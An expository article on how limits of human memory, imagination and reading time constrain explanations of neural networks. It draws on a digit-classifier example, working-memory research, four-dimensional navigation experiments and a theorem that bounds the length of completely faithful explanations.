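# How limits of human memory and imagination constrain explanations of neural networks

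## What an explanation of a neural network asks of a person

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its rules come from a training procedure rather than a programmer. The procedure starts with arbitrary settings and adjusts them, example by example, until the outputs are mostly right. The network often works well, but the people who built it usually cannot say how. An explanation is anything that helps a person understand part of what the network does, such as a paragraph, a drawing or a few examples.

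People want explanations because a model can score well on a test for bad reasons. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. They were at lower risk in the training data because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken away the care that lowered their risk. Whether a person notices such a problem depends on how much they can take in as well as on the model.

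### A network that reads digits

The usual first example is a network that recognises handwritten digits. *But what is a Neural Network?*, a lesson from the mathematics education site 3Blue1Brown, presents one small enough to describe completely. The input is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, 784 in all, each a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A neuron here is just a place that holds a number. The network has two "hidden" layers of 16 neurons each after the input, then an output layer of ten neurons, one per digit.

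Each neuron in the first hidden layer computes its number from all 784 pixels. It multiplies every pixel value by a weight of its own, adds up the products, adds one further number (the bias), and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

$$a = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{784}x_{784} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the bias is −10. A weighted sum of 12 then gives σ(2), about 0.88, while a weighted sum of 8 gives σ(−2), about 0.12, so the neuron's value roughly shows whether the sum has passed 10. The list of all 16 values for this image is the layer's activation. The next layer takes that list as input and repeats the procedure with other weights, and the output layer does the same with the list it receives. The network's answer is the digit whose output neuron has the largest value. The network has 12,960 weights and 42 biases, for a total of 13,002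 adjustable numbers, or parameters.

The first hidden layer of the small classifier does not detect short edges, and the next does not assemble them into loops and strokes, though one might hope they would. Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, in the chapter *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, describes a similar network in a similar way, but warns that the network need not work like that. 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network* reports that the trained classifier gets about 96 percent of new images right, but that its first-layer weights look "almost random". Each of the 16 neurons in that layer has one weight per pixel, so anyone can print its weights as a 28 by 28 picture, and the pictures show loose blobs. The classifier also labels an image of pure noise as a 5 with high confidence.

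Researchers describe lists like these in the language of geometry. Two numbers specify a point on a map, and three specify a point in a room. In the same way, a list of 784 pixel values is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, where a dimension is one of the independent numbers needed to specify a point. A hidden layer's activation is a point in 16 dimensions. This convention is useful because researchers can calculate distance the same way in any number of dimensions, by subtracting the two lists entry by entry, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. Olah (2014), in *Visualizing MNIST*, calculates this distance for images from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and gets 4.53 for two similar images and 12.0 for two very different ones.

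Seen this way, a network moves points around. Each layer bends the cloud of points it receives, and in a well-trained network the images of 3s end up apart from the images of 8s. Directions can also have meaning. Olah's *Visualizing Representations* (2015) describes networks that turn each word into a list of a couple of hundred numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "woman" gives roughly the same arrow as subtracting "king" from "queen". A property of the input that a network represents is called a feature, and features are often directions among the activations. In simple models, such as a credit score that depends on the debt ratio and the number of late payments, a feature is just an input variable.

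A person can easily picture a single point in 784 dimensions, because it is an image of a digit. It is hard to picture the whole cloud of 60,000 training images, or the surface along which the network separates one digit from another.

### What the explanation is about, and how good it is

"Explain the network" is too vague a request to meet. One person wants to know why a smudged image was classified as a 3, and another wants to know what the ninth hidden neuron responds to. An engineer may want to understand the whole function from 784 numbers to ten. The explanation target is what an explanation is meant to help a person understand about a model. Lipton similarly distinguishes between the entire model, its individual components and the training algorithm.

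Targets of explanation within the same model can differ enormously in size. Lipton's example is the decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions. A balanced tree of yes-or-no questions with about a million end points reaches each decision after twenty questions, so anyone can follow one decision, though hardly anyone will read the whole tree.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the model does, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They describe a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text to justify its answers. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted meaningful words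 would signal a correct answer, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the system reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information and will be wrong somewhere. How to measure that degree remains unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about this problem, notes that researchers rely on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

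Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output after seeing an explanation. In Lipton's earlier, stricter sense, a model was simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The digit classifier needs up to 12,960 multiplications per image, so at ten seconds each, a person would need up to 36 hours to reproduce one answer. The current definition requires only correct predictions, which is why Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, treat simulatability as a measure of an explanation's usefulness.

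However, a person who has never seen an explanation of the digit classifier will predict its output about 96 percent of the time by reading the digit. A fair test therefore compares predictions made with and without the explanation. It also helps to ask about changed inputs, such as when the answer will flip as someone slowly extends a 3 into an 8. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a test of this kind on language models, the networks behind chatbots. Participants saw a yes-or-no question with the model's answer and predicted its answer to an altered question, first without and then with the model's own explanation of its reasoning. The explanations improved the predictions, even though earlier work had given good reason to doubt that such explanations are faithful.

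An explanation can also be faithful without being simulatable, as *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) points out, because simulatability requires that a human make the predictions. The full list of 13,002 parameters, together with the formula above, is as faithful as an explanation can be, but nobody can predict anything by reading it.

### Three ways to exceed a reader

An explanation may be correct and still require a person to do something impossible, such as picture something nobody can visualize, keep more items in mind at once than anyone can, or read more than a lifetime allows. People often use the word "complex" for all three problems without distinguishing them, but each can occur without the others.

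Take a sphere in 20 dimensions. Its equation fits on one line:

$$x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_{20}^2 = 1$$

The unit sphere in 20 dimensions is the set of points whose squared coordinates add up to 1. This definition takes seconds to read and contains one idea. A schoolchild could use it to check that the point whose coordinates all equal 1/√20 lies on the sphere, because each coordinate squared is 1/20 and there are twenty of them, but nobody can picture the sphere.

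*Neural Networks and Deep Learning* gives a simple example of having to keep several things in mind together. A person deciding whether to go to a cheese festival gives good weather a weight of 6, a willing companion 2 and nearby public transport 2, and goes if the total exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at 5, only the weather matters. With the threshold at 3, public transport also matters, but only when the weather is bad and the companion is willing. This is an interaction, which means that the effect of one variable depends on the values of others. Its order is the number of variables involved, here three. Three conditions give eight combinations, which most people can sort out. Each output neuron of the digit classifier has sixteen inputs, which give 65,536 combinations even if each input is only on or off. The sixteen weights and the threshold would still fit on a postcard, and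 there is nothing spatial to imagine. But the effect of any one input may depend on the other fifteen, and people can keep only a few things in mind at once.

Each line in a long table of simple facts can be understood on its own and without imagination. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) uses a reading speed of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction. At that speed, reading a million lines of ten words each would take about 700 hours, or over four months of full-time work. That is possible in principle, but almost no one with another job would do it, and by the end the reader would have long forgotten the early lines. Reading a billion such lines would take 80 years without sleep.

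The digit classifier is short by this measure. Its parameters take about four and a half hours to read at five words to a number, so something other than length must make it hard to understand. *Hostages* (2026) puts the largest current networks at 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, and even the lower number would take some 4,000 years to read without a break. A machine reader has different limits. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), the AI model Claude named the right video game for three of four small game-playing networks from their raw weights. However, *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), an audit of the same ability on image classifiers, found that Claude sampled the middle layers instead of tracing them and got several specific claims wrong.

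Working around the limits of imagination can strain memory. Olah tried plotting the MNIST images two pixels at a time, with one pixel's brightness on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. Each plot is easy to see. For one pair of pixels, many of the zeros lay towards one corner and many of the nines towards the opposite one, but Olah found such insights fragile and much like luck. At ten seconds a plot, a viewer would need over 850 hours to see all 306,936 pairs, and would then have to combine the plots in memory to recover the overall shape of the data.

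### Is the difficulty in the network or in the reader?

*Visualizing MNIST* (Olah, 2014) opens with the claim that almost everything in machine learning is fundamentally very simple, but "an innate human handicap" keeps people from understanding it. People evolved to reason fluently about two and three dimensions and can manage four with some effort, while machine learning often requires reasoning about thousands or millions.

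The 2015 essay gives the best support for this. Olah considers a network with two or three neurons in each layer that tells which of two curves on a plane a point belongs to. Anyone can draw the plane after each layer and see how the layers warp it until a straight line separates the curves. The digit classifier uses the same kind of arithmetic, so the arithmetic cannot be why people fail to understand it.

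Olah drew an optimistic conclusion. The essay quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who suggested that there may be thoughts people cannot think, just as there are sounds they cannot hear. It also quotes the designer Bret Victor, who replied that people build instruments for such things. Methods that plot many-dimensional points on a flat page are such instruments. When Olah and colleagues applied one to a network that translated English into French, people who looked at the result were surprised to find the sentences grouped largely by their first word.

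However, the comparison with tiny networks does not show why they are easier to understand. A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output has nine parameters, while the classifier has 13,002. The smaller network is easier to picture, but it also has fewer parts to hold in mind and fewer numbers to read, and any of these could make the difference. The classifier's printed weights also suggest that being easy to picture is not enough. They are only sixteen flat pictures, all visible at once, but a reader still cannot see from them how the network recognises a 3.

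In a later essay, from 2015, Olah conceded that much real-world data stays incomprehensible even with sophisticated drawing methods, because its structure is "too complicated and chaotic". In a footnote, he suggested that no model a person could really understand can recognize visual patterns, a view he held seriously but did not claim to have proved.

Suzuki and Wang have since proved a result showing that part of the difficulty does not come from the reader's limits. Roughly, the length of a completely faithful explanation plus a measure of the model's error can never fall much below the complexity of the task. A model that does well at a complicated task therefore has no short explanation that captures all of its behaviour, and even a reader who could see in a thousand dimensions would need a long one. The result applies only to completely faithful explanations of the whole function, so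 it does not rule out short explanations that are partial or less faithful. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the use at hand and planning on the explanation being incomplete.

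## How much people can hold in mind and picture

How much an explanation must leave out depends on how much its reader can take in. Psychologists have measured how many items or variables a person can handle at once, and tested whether people can learn to work in a space with more than three dimensions. The memory experiments go back to the 1950s, and their results mostly agree. The experiments on a fourth dimension are few and small, and researchers still argue about what they show.

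### Seven items, or four

In 1956, the psychologist George Miller summarized evidence that people can repeat back a list of about seven items. Many people still quote seven as the capacity of short-term memory, which holds things for a few seconds while a person uses them. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argues that Miller meant seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and that the real limit is three to five chunks.

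A chunk is a group of items that a person remembers as one unit. *Which brain mechanism cannot count beyond four?* (2001), a commentary on Cowan's article, defines chunks as collections of concepts that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly with other chunks. The letters of a common word make one chunk for someone who reads the language and several for someone who does not. Grouping explains how Miller's number and Cowan's can both be right. A person who hears seven digits will often join some of them into pairs or triples, and so remember all seven as three or four chunks. Experimenters find the lower number when they make grouping difficult, for example by presenting the items too fast.

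Chunking also explains how experts seem to exceed the limit. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 of some 25 pieces correctly, and a beginner about 4. The master's advantage disappeared when the pieces were arranged randomly, because the master relied on thousands of learned arrangements, remembering the pieces in each as one chunk. Cowan and coworkers later taught people new chunks made of several items, and the number of chunks people could hold stayed the same.

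Cowan cites investigators who do not accept that there is a separate short-term store and think that the same rules of learning and memory may apply over seconds and over years. One possible resolution is that the focus of attention is limited by the number of items, while other temporary stores are limited by time. Either way, explainers face a similar practical problem, because the same explanation can be four chunks for one reader and fifteen for another. A researcher who has spent years on image classifiers can treat "a neuron that responds to curves" as one item, while a newcomer has to keep in mind what a neuron is, what counts as responding, and which curves are meant.

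### Variables that have to be considered together

Remembering a list is easier than understanding how the things on it affect each other. Suppose a model predicts how many iced drinks a café will sell in an hour. Hot weather raises the prediction from 20 drinks to 30 on a weekday, but from 20 to 50 at the weekend. The effect of heat depends on the day of the week, which makes this a two-way interaction. One short sentence can describe it: hot weather raises sales of iced drinks, especially at weekends.

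Now add a third variable, whether the schools are on holiday.

| | Weekday, cool | Weekday, hot | Weekend, cool | Weekend, hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School term | 20 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| School holidays | 20 | 40 | 20 | 45 |

During term, hot weather increases sales by 20 more drinks at the weekend than on a weekday. In the holidays, the difference is only 5. The sentence now becomes "Hot weather increases sales of iced drinks, especially at weekends, but the weekend makes less difference to this during the holidays." Most readers will need to go back to the table to check that. A fourth variable, such as whether the café has a terrace, would double the table to 16 numbers. The sentence would then have to include how the terrace changes the amount by which the holidays change the amount by which the weekend changes the effect of heat. A fifth variable would take the table to 32 numbers.

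Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested how many interacting variables people can handle. The participants were 30 academics, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005). They saw bar graphs of interactions next to incomplete descriptions, and had to complete each description to match the graphs. They were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way interactions. They also became less confident as the number of variables rose, and one said of the four-way problems that "everything fell apart and I had to go back".

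Halford and colleagues chose interactions because people cannot easily split them into smaller problems. In most tasks, someone who runs out of capacity can solve one part, note the answer and move on. The meaning of a three-way interaction depends on all three variables, so leaving one out gives a wrong answer. Anyone with a pencil could still work out a five-way interaction by subtracting pairs of numbers, then subtracting the differences, until one number remains. In the café example, that number is 5 minus 20, or −15. But someone who remembers only −15 has compressed the table into a chunk and would struggle to tell from it what happens on a hot Saturday in August.

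The bar graphs probably didn't cause the failure. Graph format affects how novices read two-way interactions, but Peebles and Ali (2015), in *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs*, found that it did not affect people who use graphs professionally in the same way. Halford's academics were presumably closer to these experts than to novices, and a general reader is unlikely to do better than the academics did.

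More recent work suggests that ordinary readers often miss things well before they reach four variables. Boger and Franconeri (2024), in *Reading a Graph Is Like Reading a Paragraph*, showed people graphs with only four bars for 15 seconds. One graph gave the heights of two children, Charlie and River, at ages 10 and 12, and River was shorter at 12 than at 10. When the bars were grouped by age, 44 percent of viewers failed to notice that a child had shrunk, but everyone noticed when the bars were grouped by child. In another graph, a phone's battery lasted longer on video calls than on audio calls, and 58 percent of viewers missed this in the unhelpful arrangement, compared with 32 percent in the helpful one.

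Four bars are within the usual limit for memory, but they form six pairs to compare. Boger and Franconeri argue that people may judge as few as one relation at a time, which makes looking at a graph more like reading sentences than recognizing a picture. The experiment measured what people notice without being told where to look, so it does not show that they cannot understand four numbers. But an explainer who prints all the relevant values cannot assume the reader has seen how they are related.

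The limit of about four applies to variables that act together. If twenty variables each add a fixed amount to a credit score, a reader can consider them one at a time. This is rarely possible with neural networks. In the digit classifier, for example, how much one pixel matters usually depends on many others, because the network squeezes its sums at every layer.

### Rules that take many words

How hard a rule is depends on more than its number of variables. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) asked why some categories are easy to learn while others that involve the same features seem incoherent. *The logic of human learning* (Chater, 2000) describes the experiments. People looked at drawings of "amoebas" that differed in simple two-valued features, such as the shape and size of their nuclei, and had to learn which ones belonged to a particular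 species. The species involved three or four features and had two to four members.

Suppose that a nucleus is round or angular, large or small, and dark or pale. That makes eight kinds of amoeba, and each of the following species contains exactly four of them:

- The nucleus is round.
- The nucleus is round and large, or angular and small.
- The nucleus has an odd number of the properties round, large and dark.

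Someone who memorized the members one at a time would find all three species equally hard, since each has four. Feldman found that difficulty instead followed Boolean complexity, which *A note on the complexity of Boolean concepts* defines as the length of the shortest formula that is logically equivalent to the rule. Counting how often a formula has to mention a feature, the first species has a length of 1 and the second a length of 4. The third needs 10 mentions if the formula can use only "and", "or" and "not":

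$$\big(R \wedge ((L \wedge D) \vee (\bar L \wedge \bar D))\big) \vee \big(\bar R \wedge ((L \wedge \bar D) \vee (\bar L \wedge D))\big)$$

Here R, L and D stand for round, large and dark, and a bar means "not". The third species is also a pure three-way interaction. Knowing that a nucleus is round and large gives no information about whether the amoeba belongs to the species, because membership still depends on whether the nucleus is dark.

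An obvious weakness of the measure is that length depends on the vocabulary. In a language with a single word for "both or neither", the second rule would need two mentions instead of four. English already has the phrase "an odd number of", which makes the third rule short to write, though a reader still has to count properties each time. Chater thought Feldman had established an important result within the restricted domain of two-valued features, and asked how far it would generalize. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), including Feldman, place it at the high point of an older line of research that explained difficulty by the form of the rule, before other researchers turned to different accounts of concepts.

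A network's activations are graded numbers, not yes-or-no features, so Feldman's formula lengths are unlikely to predict exactly how hard a network is to explain. The result is more useful as a warning that an explanation naming only three features can still be very hard to learn if the rule connecting them is long.

### Pointing home in a four-dimensional maze

According to the University of Queensland, Halford concluded more broadly from the graph experiment that people can conceive of at most four dimensions and that nobody would understand a five-dimensional world. The experiment cannot establish this, because variables in a graph do not behave like directions in space, which can be turned into one another by rotation. To find out whether people can understand a fourth spatial dimension, researchers have to place them in an environment that has one.

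A fourth dimension would be a direction at right angles to left–right, up–down and forward–back. Nobody can build such a space, but a computer can calculate what an eye inside it would see. *Higher Dimensional Graphics* (2021) points out that every method of showing four-dimensional content to the human eye has to reduce its dimensions, whether on a flat screen or in virtual reality. The viewer must infer the missing dimension from what remains, much as people see depth in a flat photograph.

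In *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans*, Aflalo and Graziano (2008) used a computer game to test whether people could learn to reason about four-dimensional space. Five adults played at home, typically for 15 minutes to an hour a day over several weeks. The player travelled along a corridor with four straight stretches and three right-angle bends: one to the left or right, one up or down, and one along the fourth dimension. The game labelled the two directions of the fourth dimension "hot" and "cold" and tinted objects red or blue to help the player keep track. At the end, with the entrance out of sight, the player had to turn and point straight back to it. The game then displayed the error in degrees.

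Someone who pointed at random would be wrong by 90° on average. A player could do better than that with ordinary three-dimensional skill, by ignoring one stretch of corridor and keeping track of the other three. Aflalo and Graziano simulated a player who did this and made no other mistakes, and the average error was 28°. Leaving out one stretch would give an error of exactly 30° if all four had the same length, whereas the stretches in the game varied from three to six units. A player therefore had to get clearly below 28° to show that they were using all four dimensions.

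| Participant | 4D mazes | Minutes in 4D mazes | Error in first ten | Error in last ten | Error in last ten 3D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 323 | 97.2° | 15.7° | 17.0° |
| 2 | 82 | 189 | 78.6° | 15.6° | 13.3° |
| 3 | 52 | 98 | 64.3° | 7.6° | 11.6° |
| 4 | 62 | 242 | 62.1° | 16.8° | 6.6° |
| 5 | 164 | 215 | 72.5° | 28.1° | 14.8° |

Four of the five participants became more accurate in four dimensions than three-dimensional skill alone could explain. Participant 1's results show the usual pattern most clearly. The error fell from chance to about 46° within 20 mazes and barely changed for the next 120, a level that three-dimensional skill alone could explain. It then fell to about 16° within a few dozen mazes. Participants 1 and 3 ended up slightly more accurate in four dimensions than in three, although averages over ten mazes are too rough to give that difference much weight.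 Participant 5's error stopped falling at almost exactly 28°, the error that perfect three-dimensional skill would give, and nobody knows whether more practice would have reduced it.

Aflalo and Graziano also argued against some simpler explanations. Players could not have memorized the mazes, since the program drew from a library of 100 and participant 3 had learned the task by about the 30th attempt. They also could not treat "hot" and "cold" as a separate reading to add at the end, like a temperature. Players could only move forward or backward, so they had to turn at each bend. After a turn to the left, whatever had been ahead was on the right, and after a turn towards hot, it was in the cold direction. A stretch of the maze that began in the fourth dimension could end up above or behind the player, so the player had to keep track of all four directions through every turn.

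### Distances, volumes and moving cubes

*Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* (Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh, 2020) reviews the experiments that followed, most of which asked people to judge objects. In 2009, Ambinder, Wang and colleagues used virtual reality to show four adults the four-dimensional version of a tetrahedron one solid slice at a time, much as a medical scan shows a body in flat slices. Participants judged the distance between two corners or the angle of a surface, without being told whether they were right. The true values accounted for between 29 and 81 percent of the variation in their answers, depending on the person and the condition.

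Participants did clearly better than guessing, and because they received no feedback, they could not have found a trick by trial and error. Ambinder and colleagues concluded that people used visual imagery instead of algebra, but called this imagery "primitive and short lived". *A case study on human learning of four-dimensional objects in virtual reality* (Wang, 2009) found that one experienced observer could learn to judge distances without handling the objects, and from several kinds of display. This shows that such learning is possible, but a single observer cannot show how common it is.

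Wang later objected that the lengths and angles judged in such tasks are one- and two-dimensional properties, even when the object has four dimensions. In a 2014 study, Wang therefore asked three adults to judge hypervolume, the four-dimensional counterpart of volume, while they watched objects rotate. Their judgements rose with the true hypervolume, with coefficients from 0.44 to 0.73, where zero would mean no relation. Frank replied in *Four-Dimensional Representation in Human Cognition and Difficulties with Demonstrations* (2014), and the two disagreed over whether the task requires a four-dimensional representation. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because an object with a large hypervolume will usually also look large in three dimensions, so a person who judges only the visible size will often be roughly right.

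Miwa and colleagues gave twelve people up to three hours to explore a hypercube, the four-dimensional version of a cube, before testing them. A hypercube has 16 corners and 32 edges, compared with a cube's 8 and 12, and its sides are eight cubes. In one test, participants had to find their way between points around the hypercube. Eight reached at least 70 percent of their target points, three did poorly and one dropped out. In another test, each side had its own colour and participants had to say, for instance, which colour was opposite green. Seven scored at least 70 percent.

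*Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces* (He, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested perception more directly. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and saw two objects, one rotating rigidly and the other changing shape as it rotated. They had three seconds to say which was rigid. This is hard for a hypercube because its three-dimensional image stretches and folds as it rotates, even though the hypercube itself keeps its shape. Six people took part, including one of the researchers. The researchers excluded one participant who scored 55 percent, where guessing would give 50. The other five scored between 65 and 83 percent from a fixed viewpoint, and between 90 and 100 percent once they could move their heads.

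The main finding was that participants did about as well with hypercubes as with ordinary cubes. With only five participants, though, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that there was none. In the second experiment, the accuracy difference came close to significance and response times did differ. Participants did not noticeably improve from one session to the next. According to He and colleagues, people may simply have been using visual abilities they already had to pick up the relevant cues. The researchers called the result "3 1/2 D perception" because participants used four-dimensional information but there was no evidence that they experienced a full four-dimensional object.

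In *Expertise and Experience in VR-supported learning*, Collins, Regenbrecht and Langlotz (2021) ran the largest of these experiments. After a first study with 22 people, they recruited 70 for a second, including 22 from fields such as mathematics and physics. Participants looked at wireframe figures in virtual reality, half of them hypercubes and half impossible shapes, and said which were real. They also had eight minutes to solve up to eight puzzles by turning one hypercube until it matched another. They then explored a hypercube freely for ten minutes and repeated both tests.

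When participants accepted a figure as a real hypercube, they were right 58 percent of the time before exploring and 67 percent afterwards, when the experts reached 74 percent and the others 64. On the puzzles, the typical participant solved three of eight both before and after, though the experts' average rose from 3.1 to 3.8. Some participants said they were still turning the hypercube by trial and error. The results count against the complaint that the effect appears only in a handful of people, but the effect was small after ten minutes. Some of the improvement may just reflect practice, because everyone took the same tests twice and no comparison group skipped the exploration.

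### Doing the task without seeing the space

Wang's more serious objection to the maze experiment was that a player could find the way back by algebra. The player would need to remember four lengths and four directions, update the directions by rule at each bend, and then aim in the right proportions. Four lengths are about what Cowan's limit allows. Aflalo and Graziano's 28° benchmark does not exclude this strategy, since it only rules out players who ignore a dimension. Aflalo and Graziano suggested that the brain may navigate by general rules for handling distances and turns instead of a built-in map of three-dimensional space. If so, participants learned some new rules, and it remains unknown whether they could picture the maze.

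Ogmen and colleagues compare this with experiments in which people wore glasses that turned the world upside down. After practice, they could ride a bicycle through city streets, but the world generally still looked upside down to them. People may likewise learn to do four-dimensional tasks without learning to picture four dimensions, and a test that measures only correct answers cannot show whether they can picture them.

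People's reports of looking at four-dimensional figures support this. *A Live Experience of Four-Dimensional Structure* describes how the flat outline of a hypercube can look like up to 28 three-dimensional arrangements, with the viewer's impression switching between them. Each arrangement is a correct local view of part of the hypercube. The viewer therefore sees many three-dimensional pieces one after another and has to combine them in memory, where the limit of about four applies again.

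With a few hours of practice and immediate feedback, some adults can navigate accurately in four dimensions, and many can make rough judgements about size and shape. Nobody has shown that people can picture a four-dimensional object the way they picture a box. The studies' samples are too small to show what proportion of people could learn to navigate in four dimensions, or why some apparently cannot.

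### From four dimensions to 784

For someone explaining a neural network, it matters more whether such training could be extended to many more dimensions. A three-dimensional image of a four-dimensional space leaves out only one dimension, and Aflalo and Graziano could use colour to give the player a hint about it. A three-dimensional image of a point in 784 dimensions leaves out 781, which is too many for colour to indicate separately.

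The number of independent ways an object can rotate also grows quickly with the number of dimensions. It equals the number of pairs of dimensions, or n(n − 1)/2 for n dimensions. That is three in ordinary space and six in the four-dimensional maze, where players needed between 98 and 323 minutes to get as far as they did. It is 120 in the 16 dimensions of one of the digit classifier's hidden layers, and 306,936 in the 784 dimensions of its input.

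Being able to follow part of the space also helps less and less. Imagine a maze with n stretches of equal length, each in a different dimension, and a player who keeps perfect track of k of them and ignores the rest. When this player points back to the entrance, the error θ is given by

$$\cos\theta = \sqrt{k/n}$$

With three stretches out of four, the error is 30°, close to Aflalo and Graziano's benchmark. A player with perfect four-dimensional skill would be off by 60° in a 16-dimensional maze. In a 784-dimensional maze, the same player would be off by almost 86°, close to the 90° error from pointing at random. The algebraic method would still work, and a computer could carry it out instantly, but a person would have to remember 784 lengths.

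## Choosing what to explain

An explainer can do little about the limits of a reader's memory and imagination, but can choose to explain something that fits within them. For the digit classifier, there are at least six things one could explain.

| Explanation target | What the reader has to take in | A question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 13,002 numbers and a formula | What exactly will the network calculate? |
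| The whole input–output function | An answer for every possible image | Where does it go wrong? |
| One output | One image and what mattered in it | Why did it read this smudge as a 3? |
| One internal part | One neuron, its inputs and its effects | What does the ninth hidden neuron respond to? |
| The training process | A short program and 60,000 labelled images | Why can it read digits but not letters? |
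| The concept the behaviour follows | "It reads digits" | What will it probably answer for a clear 7? |

A reader who knows only that the network classifies digits can predict its answer to a clear 7, while someone who has spent months studying one hidden neuron may not be able to. But studying that neuron might help explain why the network classifies pure noise as a 5, which the general description cannot explain.

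### The weights

Anyone can download the weights of many models, and the weights describe each model completely. Suzuki and Wang calculate how long a person would take to read them. A language model with 7 billion parameters, which is very small by the standards of 2026, takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits per parameter. A person reading English prose at normal speed, day and night, reads about 4 billion bits in a year, so reading the model would take 14 years. Rounding the parameters to 4 bits each would still leave seven years of reading.

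These figures are generous because they assume that a person can read strings of arbitrary numbers as densely packed as prose. If each number takes five words to say, reading 7 billion parameters would take 280 years. Remembering them would be even harder. The record for reciting the digits of pi is 70,000, or about 233,000 bits, and the small model contains about 240,000 times as many bits.

Researchers still do not understand how neural networks do what they do, even though a computer can use the weights to calculate exactly what a model will do with any input. Researchers can also measure every value inside the network without error, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any number. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that a biologist in the same position would know every reaction in every cell of the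 body.

### A limit on complete explanations

Perhaps most of those 56 billion bits are padding, and a clever writer could describe the same behaviour on a page. Suzuki and Wang's theorem limits how far this can go. For a single input, it states that

$$-\log_2 Q(y\mid x) + L\,|e_x| + 2\log_2\!\big(L\,|e_x|+1\big) \;\ge\; C(y\mid x) + c$$

Apart from the small terms, the model's surprise at the right answer plus the length of the explanation must be at least the complexity of the answer. The symbols have the following meanings:

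- *x* is an input and *y* is the output that the model should give. *Q*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model assigns to *y*, and −log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) is its surprise, measured in bits. The surprise is 0 if the model was certain of *y*, 1 if it gave *y* a probability of one half, and about 10 if it gave *y* one chance in a thousand. Better models have lower surprise on average.
- *e<sub>x</sub>* is a completely faithful explanation of what the model does with *x*, |*e<sub>x</sub>*| is its length in characters, and *L* is the number of bits per character, which is 7 for plain English text. "Completely faithful" means that a fixed computer program could use the explanation to work out the probability of every possible output, to any number of decimal places.
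- The second logarithm is a small correction. For an explanation of 10,000 bits, it adds about 27.
- *C*(*y*|*x*) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity of *y*, which is the length of the shortest program that prints *y* when given *x*. A million repetitions of "01" have a very low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million bits.
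- *c* is a constant, possibly negative, that does not depend on the model, the input or the output.

The proof uses the explanation to build a program that prints *y*. A computer that has the explanation can calculate the model's probabilities and use them to design a code that gives shorter codewords to more probable outputs. The codeword for *y* then needs about as many bits as the surprisal of *y* under the model. The explanation, the codeword and a fixed decoder together form the program, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest program that prints *y*.

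Suzuki and Wang then average this over all the inputs and outputs the model will encounter. If the right answers are complex and the model usually gives them high probability, the explanations have to be long on average. An explanation of the whole function also contains an explanation of what the model does with each input, so it must be at least about as long as any of those.

Suppose a model gives the phone number of anyone in a city of a million people, and the phone company assigned the seven-digit numbers at random. The model is always right, so its surprise is zero. A single number takes about 23 bits, so the theorem allows a very short explanation of one answer, such as the number itself. But if the input is the full list of names, the right output is a list of a million numbers, or about 23 million bits, and no completely faithful explanation of the model can be much shorter than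 that. "It looks people up in the phone book" is not completely faithful, because nobody could work out a number from it, but it tells most users what they want to know.

### What the theorem leaves open

Suzuki and Wang use length because it is much easier to define than understanding, and because nobody can understand an explanation that is too long to read. A long explanation might be easy to understand if it repeats itself. They reply that someone could shorten such an explanation by describing the repetition, and the theorem would apply to the shorter version.

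However, a short explanation can still be useless. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that compressing a file into a zip archive does not make it easier to understand. Similarly, a perfect chess player always chooses the move with the best result it can guarantee, and takes the first in alphabetical order if several are equally good. Together with the rules of chess, that one-sentence description is a completely faithful explanation of the player's behaviour, because a computer with unlimited time could work out every move from it. But a human reader could not use it to predict a single move in a typical middle game. Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program but not how long it takes to run, and Suzuki and Wang leave running time to future work.

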